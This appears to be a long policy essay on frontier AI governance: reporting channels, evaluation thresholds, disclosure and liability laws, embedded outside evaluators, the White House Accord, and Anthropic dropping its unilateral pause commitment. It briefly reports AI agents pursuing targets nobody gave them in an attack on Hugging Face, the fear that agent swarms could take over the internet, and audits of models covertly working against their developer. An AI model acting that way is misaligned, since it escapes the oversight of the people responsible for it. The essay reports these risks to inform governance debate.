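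Reporting channels are for cases where the normal route fails. Anthropic's staff can report a possible breach of its policy anonymously or by name. They have a choice of recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a director if the complaint is about that officer. The board hears about reports every quarter, even those the company couldn't substantiate, and Anthropic promises to protect those who report. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach, which is sensible because most people with a doubt aren't ready to accuse anyone.

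Staff can only object to what they can see. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance were to receive complete Risk Reports. Now at least 200 employees receive the complete reports, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. This lowers the risk of leaks, but it also means fewer people could raise objections. Anonymity also gives an objector little protection when only five people know about a test result.

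Former employees are useful witnesses if they are free to talk. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Anthropic's policy rules out non-disparagement agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns. These are still promises by companies about how they will treat their own critics, and the law offers firmer protection in some places.

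Audits can catch problems that nobody reports. Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy found that one round of tests had finished three days late, and that staff had replaced some of the specified test tasks without first updating the policy. The company now commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers procedure and not substance, so a reviewer would notice a late test more readily than a bad judgment.

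### A result near the threshold

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model next Monday. The developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards if the model correctly answers at least 40% of a set of hard biology questions. A week before the launch, the model answers 38 out of 100 correctly.

The standard error of that score is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 100) ≈ 4.9 percentage points,

so a model that really belongs above the threshold could easily have scored 38%. Commercial pressure enters here, before anyone has argued about money. The evaluator can write "below the threshold" or "too close to call", and everyone knows which phrase the product team is hoping for. A rule from the risk function that any score within two standard errors counts as a crossing would take the choice away from the evaluator.

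On Tuesday the risk officer asks for 300 new questions and a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability, which will take ten days. The product manager offers 50 questions by Friday. This compromise would settle almost nothing, because it would reduce the standard error only to about 4.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the longer test.

The manager appeals to the chief executive on Wednesday. A rival is about to release its own model, and each week of delay will cost $50 million. The risk officer has no comparable figure for the risk. The chief executive could still keep the release date by treating the model as over the threshold and applying the stronger safeguards, if somebody has tested them. Otherwise, he could release the model only to vetted customers, or wait.

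The risk officer is best placed to resist a launch if a refusal puts it on hold and only the board can fire the officer or set their pay. The chief executive might be able to overrule a refusal, but only in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee and two days for the committee to step in before the launch. Without those two days, the directors would be reviewing the model after its public release.

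At Anthropic, the officer's refusal should be enough to stop the launch, since the policy requires approval from both executives. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend delay and be overruled, and stopping the launch would then depend on how soon the Safety and Security Committee found out. At Google DeepMind, the councils themselves would have to reject the safety case to stop the launch. In any of these companies, an auditor should later check whether someone dropped awkward questions from the test after Monday's result.

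### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The directors' basic duty stayed the same, because the company was already a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document it filed to sell the shares, states that directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

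This gives directors more freedom than they would have in an ordinary company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), cites Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Directors who distrusted Musk still had to accept his offer because it was so far above their advisers' valuation of the company. A public benefit corporation's board could have weighed factors besides price. However, this freedom doesn't create an obligation to the public. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form allows directors to balance other interests without making them directly accountable to anyone else for doing so, and gives this as a reason for having a Trust.

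The listing brought in many owners who may want faster growth, and Anthropic has limited their power to push for it. Its seven co-founders jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. They normally decide by majority how to cast those votes, so Dario Amodei can't do so alone, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic also warns buyers in the filing that its decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Shareholders who bought after reading that warning have weaker grounds to complain when a launch is delayed.

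Outside investors can still sell their shares. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and then settled at around $1.3 trillion, Scripps News reports. An employee's shares worth $1 million at the peak would have fallen to about $650,000. Employees who might have objected to a risky launch can now see each day how much a delay could cost them, and no voting structure protects them from such losses.

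The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one by six weeks, delays he called costly. So a listed company can accept losses for safety, at least when its chief executive wants to. It is still untested whether the board or the Trust could impose the same losses on an unwilling chief executive.

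The listing did make it easier for shareholders to enforce the directors' duty to balance the three interests. Under Delaware law, shareholders who sue over this duty must together own at least 2% of a private company. In a listed company, they need either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a value of $1.3 trillion, 2% would be $26 billion. Shareholders can sue because directors neglected safety or because they neglected profit, and the second complaint may well be more common. People harmed by a model can't sue under this duty unless they own enough shares.

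## Making the duties enforceable through law and outside review

A company can rewrite its own policy or overrule its risk officer, and the people it endangers can't hold it to its promises. A law can require the company to disclose what it knows, submit to audits, or get permission before it trains or releases a model. Courts can make it pay for harm, and insurers can charge it for the risk in advance. Each of these methods depends on institutions and measurements that mostly don't exist yet for AI.

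### What each kind of rule needs

Disclosure rules are the quickest to set up, because developers already publish frameworks and test results that a legislature can use as templates. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, makes this point about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. She says the main weakness is that the developer writes both the framework and the report, and decides what to redact as a trade secret. To make disclosure work, she would add a fixed list of contents, a schedule, a confidential full copy for a regulator, and someone to settle disputes over redactions.

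An audit needs a standard to judge the company against, access to the evidence, and an auditor independent enough to report bad findings. If the standard is the company's own framework, the auditor can check whether the company kept its commitments but not whether those commitments are strong enough. For example, the auditor couldn't fault a developer over sabotage if its framework made no commitments about it.

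Licensing, or any other power to block a model, needs a definition of what is too dangerous, officials who can test for it, and a fast and fair procedure. It is the only method that can stop a known danger before it causes harm, but it also does the most damage if officials are wrong or biased.

Liability works without anyone having to predict the danger. But the victims have to show that the model contributed to the harm and that the developer was careless, and the developer has to be able to pay. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $10 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1.3 billion a year. It would therefore have a financial reason to spend too little on safety even if the courts worked perfectly.

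In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's position on liability and agrees with it. Amodei wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain responsible in proportion to their fault. He also thinks that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits, but that lawsuits alone can't ensure safety.

Insurance would make an AI company pay for some of the risk before anything goes wrong. Covering a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion loss would cost at least $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halved the risk could save the company $50 million of that. But the insurer needs a trustworthy estimate of the risk to set the price, and one flaw in a popular model could bring claims from thousands of customers at once. Nuclear power poses a similar problem. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators buy private insurance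 and share larger losses through an industry pool, and the law caps their total liability. A similar scheme for AI could cover the damage from a serious cyberattack, but the public would still bear the largest risks.

### What the laws require

The table compares the European Union's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk with the frontier AI laws of California and New York.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
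|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply to those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
| What the developer publishes | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risk | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
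| What it reports to officials | Its framework, model reports and serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Outside review | The Code calls for independent evaluators, with exceptions | None required, but the developer must disclose any it used | None required |
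| Start date | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

None of these rules sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. California and New York require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but each developer decides how much risk its framework allows. The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended law dropped that ban.

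The European rules come closest to requiring a level of safety. The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Companies that sign the Code must define in advance what level of risk they would accept, and must not proceed with a model that exceeds it. The developer still proposes the level, but the AI Office can question it, and the European Commission can order the developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

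A developer can also write one framework for the law and another for its own use. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will give regulators one document and use a different one "for real". Anthropic may instead want to experiment in its own policy without risking a fine. Either way, California will find it much harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

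For a company with $40 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion in Europe and $1 million per violation in California. If a delayed launch costs the company $50 million a week, $1 million equals less than four hours of delay. The company might still comply to avoid bad publicity, and fines for several violations could add up, but California's fine alone gives it little reason to wait for a test result.

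OpenAI describes Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws as a consensus that Congress could adopt nationally. Khan replies that the existing rules and voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Khan worries most that Congress could override the state laws years before federal officials had working tests to replace them.

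### A test that can't stop a release

Under OpenAI's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test every frontier model before release. But CAISI couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the result. Khan concludes that the requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI can keep up with them. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and CAISI can complete 12 tests. Eight of the 20 models would reach the public without a finished test.

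A test can do some good even if no one has the power to block the model's release. A bad result could warn customers, embarrass the company and help anyone who later sued it. But these pressures build slowly, and a company facing heavy competition might release the model anyway. They are least useful where a single release could do irreversible harm.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a stronger one. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would require the largest developers to publish a risk report every six months and have an independent evaluator review it publicly. A government agency could then act in any of four situations:

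- The developer has not completed and published the required documents or evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying more covered models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic offers several optional limits on this power. Under one, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. If a lenient evaluator cleared a dangerous model, officials could challenge the evaluator's qualifications or access, but not the conclusion. That limit would make it very important who chooses the evaluator. Anthropic suggests that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers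 at random, particularly when the stakes are high. That would be much better than letting developers choose.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic based on this framework. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an evaluator who found a sufficiently grave risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release. No other agency could suspend the model. The harm would have to reach $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, a threshold that mirrors SB 53's.

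The damage threshold matters little for existential risk, since any existential catastrophe would far exceed it. The burden of proof is a bigger problem. A judge would protect developers from officials with a political grudge, but would also have to choose between experts on a question the experts can't settle. The bill might work better if the model stayed off the market until the judge ruled. Anthropic's framework mentions temporary orders for imminent risks, which a court would have to confirm within a set time.

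### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further than the June framework. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes its five principles. The first would require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents. The second would require tests by government agencies or organizations they license, and would let the government block training and internal use as well as public release. The third would place embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with roughly an employee's access, in every frontier company. The other two would limit how soon a new model can help build its successors and how fast capabilities advance.

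Adding training and internal use is the most important change because a model could escape its developer's control before release. Amodei would also require officials to follow a defined procedure so that they don't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

Mowshowitz supports the first two principles but doubts that they would have much effect. He can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game, and he points out that the major developers already test their models before release. Embedded evaluators could help, because they can compare a report with what is happening inside the company. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, so his federal law would set a minimum.

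### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

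The accord's four layers are close to the three lines model with the board added, and a company that adopted them in full would have better internal oversight than some developers have had. But the accord has no penalties. It also doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe one way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The reports go to the board, and no layer requires the company to publish them. A company could hire a lenient auditor, keep the findings private and still claim to have complied. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

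The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. Common standards would give auditors a firmer basis for their work than each company's own framework. But companies writing them together may settle on whatever the least careful member already does. A standards body would need voting members from outside the industry, and a regulator or court willing to treat its standards as the minimum. The accord leaves room for this, since its signatories accept that turning the four layers into law may make sense.

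### Evaluators inside the companies

Even a voluntary accord can have some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16 and said they supported its commitments under the accord. The agreements also followed a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz sets out the terms at OpenAI, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes those at Anthropic.

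| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, using training data, checkpoints and monitoring records | Six people for four months; two public reports, with redactions |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR proposed; a second assessment still needs an agreed scope |
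| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about models that only OpenAI staff use |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
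| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. This reasonably protects against rumor, but it weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, which is hearing about problems that nobody has written down.

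These terms are much better than those outside testers used to get. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published.

OpenAI's arrangement with outside assessors still falls short of Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, can speak only to certain people, and are there only for short pilot projects. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the primary function of an embedded evaluator. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during outside safety work, say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why they were negotiating over small improvements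 in access when Altman had already promised access. The three may resent their former employer, but the published terms support their complaint. OpenAI says that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that the industry has not yet agreed on norms for such work. That is a fair reason to start with a pilot, as long as broader access follows.

Anthropic gives six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. It can require redactions in narrow categories but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and newer ones get fewer privileges than METR. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

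Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators partly because they may also work for its rivals. It generally tries to share those details after internal approval if the stakes justify it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Withholding them could matter for safety, since a change in how a model reasons may make it harder to monitor. Anthropic then has to decide whether the withheld details are relevant to a risk the evaluator may not know about.

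The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters account, based on unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

METR's funding helps it stay independent. It takes no money from AI companies and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports. But Anthropic chooses its reviewers and can decline to renew an arrangement. It compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Until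 a law gives AI evaluators the same protection, an evaluator that publishes a damaging report risks losing its access.

### The case against new rules

Opponents of new rules argue that compliance would protect the largest companies, which can absorb the costs and influence the standards more easily than new competitors can. The Blaze makes this argument against Amodei's plan to slow AI development. It also recalls that OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of fake news and spam that now look exaggerated. Past false alarms are a good reason to demand evidence before blocking a model. Outsiders would get that evidence through disclosure, so the false alarms are a poor argument against requiring it.

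A critic quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) objects that Anthropic's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is about 1% of what today's frontier models use, so it would cover far more than frontier models. But the framework's separate conditions on AI revenue and research spending would exempt nearly all startups. The rules could still affect a new competitor just as it became large enough to challenge the leaders.

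Some critics prefer a different kind of rule. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), written for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, proposes punishing harmful uses of AI and setting one national standard for transparency about models. Punishing users makes sense for fraud or hiring discrimination, where courts can act after the harm, but it does little about a terrorist who expects to die or a model that no one is controlling. The roadmap also calls for protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks, so it doesn't rely on punishment alone.

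The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* prefers standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which are usually voluntary, to government mandates. Voluntary standards are easier to update, which is valuable when tests become obsolete within months, and many companies adopt them. But Amodei argues for compulsion because a single company that ignores the rules can endanger everyone, and a voluntary standard cannot force that company to comply. A workable compromise would let a standards institute keep updating the tests while the law required developers to run them and gave an agency power to act on the results.

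Hot Air also argues that American rules would leave Chinese developers free to catch up. Amodei would combine his rules with export controls on chips, but American law can't make a Chinese laboratory admit an evaluator. The objection is stronger against slowing development than against requiring incident reports or audits, which would reduce a developer's lead far less.

Congress seems unlikely to pass any of this. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have said that AI will be a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto whatever they passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override it was possible but unlikely.

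## Acting when one developer's restraint is not enough

If Congress passes nothing, each developer will go on deciding for itself how much risk to take, while everyone bears the total. Suppose five developers each impose an independent 1% risk of catastrophe. Together they impose

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

A developer that withdraws removes its own share of the risk, but the other four, at 1% each, still impose a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. The gain shrinks if those four speed up to win the customers and staff it gave up. If their risk rises to 1.2% each, the total is 4.7%, and above about 1.25% each, the total is higher than before the withdrawal. If all five had stayed in business and halved their risk, the total would have fallen to 2.5%.

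### Why each developer keeps going

Suppose, again with invented figures, that going ahead is worth $20 billion to each of the five companies, and that the owners of each would count a catastrophe as a $1 trillion loss to themselves. Whether or not the others stop, a company that stops cuts the risk by about one percentage point. That is worth about $10 billion to it, half of what it gives up. If all five stop, the risk falls by 4.9 points, which is worth $49 billion to each company, and each still gives up only $20 billion. This is a collective action problem, because each company does better by continuing even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

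The usual remedy is an agreement in which each party holds back if the others do. But this works only if they all want everyone to hold back. A company that thinks the risks are a tenth as large would value a joint stop at only $5 billion, so it would refuse to sign and would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, believes some companies not far behind the leaders think this way. If he is right, an agreement among the worried companies would leave out those whose participation matters most. Someone would have to compel those companies to hold back or change their minds about the danger.

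### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote made an exception to this commitment. In 2023 the exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

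Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic cited the collective action problem. If it paused while others trained and deployed without strong safeguards, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

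The new policy separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep protections against biological and chemical misuse that are at least as strong as its existing ones. It now recommends security at level 4 on RAND's scale for the industry, after presenting it as a future commitment in the old policy. Anthropic says of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

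Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The two rules may lead to the same result when everyone knows that rivals are careless. They differ most when nobody can tell what rivals are doing, because Anthropic would then keep its strong safeguards under the old policy but stay with the weaker ones under the new policy.

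The policy also contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The table gives them in the wording of July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and is in the lead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
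| Competitors have strong safeguards | "strong evidence" that all competitors with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a better safeguard | "strong evidence" that it is a significant improvement, and that Anthropic could match it at comparable or lower cost | To "make a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

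A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in September that Claude Opus 5.5 had not crossed it, so the first two promises did not yet apply to it. They may soon matter. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR later estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, and thought AI itself was much of the reason. Anthropic's threshold uses a broader measure and an earlier baseline, so the estimate doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it.

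Neither promise covers the case that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing", an option it made explicit in April. And because the second promise requires evidence about *all* competitors, one secretive or careless company can release Anthropic from it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* similarly criticizes Anthropic's June pledge to slow down if every rival did, calling it "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

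### Whether it was right to drop it

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wanted to push companies to build safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He denies that a voluntary pause was ever a central aim. He thinks the old policy partly succeeded. In his view, Anthropic's defenses against biological and chemical misuse are stronger because a public goal made many departments cooperate on work that each might have put off.

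His main complaint is about how the policy affected Anthropic's judgment. If staff had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company would have had to pause or slow down. He thought this could last years, because he saw no quick way to secure the weights against state attackers. He therefore felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted a policy that let it acknowledge a high risk without triggering a pause or slowdown that he considered bad for the company and the world.

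He also doubts that a pause would have served as an alarm. Anthropic's biology tests reached a point where they could show neither that the risk was low nor that it was high, and he expects tests for other dangers to stay that inconclusive for a long time. He thinks a company that paused at that stage would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that whoever is leading a race can most credibly propose ending it without a winner. He accepts that a unilateral pause might be right one day, but he doesn't accept that anyone can specify the conditions in advance.

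The point about distorted judgment is persuasive, but it applies to any rule that makes a finding of danger burdensome for the company, including the laws that Anthropic now supports. A policy can protect the finding from distortion by removing that burden or by letting someone outside the company make the finding. Version 3.0 relied mostly on removing the burden and required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

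Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but write in a personal capacity, were rather negative about the change at first and became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and honored it, but fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and add other measures, which they think was best. They value the Risk Reports because these cover some internal models and explain decisions to proceed, which no other developer did in a structured way.

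They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and they doubt that publishing a report of high risk would cause the same reaction. Other companies might copy the retreat but leave out the reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. And if only regulation can solve a collective action problem, then by Anthropic's own argument it should have been pushing harder for regulation at the time. Amodei's proposals later in the year partly address this criticism.

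Some people had relied on the promise, and their complaint stands whatever the merits of the new policy. Williams and Freund say that many people took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Karnofsky likewise holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. An employee who chose Anthropic over a rival because of the promise, or a legislator who thought a law less urgent because of it, can't easily reverse that decision. Given the footnote, Anthropic didn't simply break its word, but a company that benefits from a misunderstanding about its safety ought to correct the misunderstanding before the promise becomes inconvenient. When a company makes a voluntary commitment, outsiders now have good reason to ask who could stop the company from withdrawing it.

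### Slowing down together

Researchers had worked out how developers might pause jointly well before any developer tried to. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work of their own. They study the danger, add precautions, and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. The pause could be voluntary or required by a contract, a shared auditor or the law. Because the others pause too, a company that finds a danger doesn't fall behind for reporting it. But one failed test interrupts work at every participating company, so each has a reason to hope that nobody tests too thoroughly.

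In 2026 the pressure came first from employees of frontier AI companies, who signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The signatures don't commit employers to anything, but they make it harder for each company to claim that its staff would never accept a slowdown.

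In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive gives two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

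Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators in each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian states as far as it can be verified. Anthropic committed only to the first. In the second, competitors who agree to hold back a product may violate antitrust law, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination will need government support. The evaluators come first because companies can't keep to a joint speed limit unless they can check each other's speed.

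On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January for its next model. The company wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continues. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

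Amodei, quoted by WSOC-TV, calls a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. American companies could therefore slow down together for months without a treaty, but probably not for the extra year or two that Amodei would like. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger, which would allow a longer slowdown.

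Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model in research meant to make later models more capable, but may use it for safety and security work. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at about 60 to 90 days and lets a regulator extend it, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The wait is meant to give human researchers time to examine each model before it helps build the next.

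How much the wait slows development depends heavily on its length. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to build each model with the help of the last one. If all work stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16%, to 104 days, and a 90-day wait would double it. In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. So the experiment does little to slow a company's research, but it tests whether the company can do that research under such a rule.

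Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides what counts as safety research rather than capabilities research. It also found that the company's stock-market filing of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". The earlier disclosure makes the November announcement less of a new sacrifice, but it also makes the delay more believable, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff inside Anthropic could settle most of these doubts if the company let them confirm the dates and inspect how it used new models during the delay.

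Amodei's essay mostly proposed limits on speed. A few hours later, OpenAI proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that even perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it went far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They add that OpenAI makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

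Their argument also bears on gradual disempowerment, since people can't judge the decisions of a system that no one can follow, even if it behaves well. But the proposal gives no number for the limit and doesn't establish who would set or enforce it. Altman calls it "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Until other developers accept a limit and a way to measure it, the proposal doesn't require OpenAI to give up anything.

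### Agreements between states

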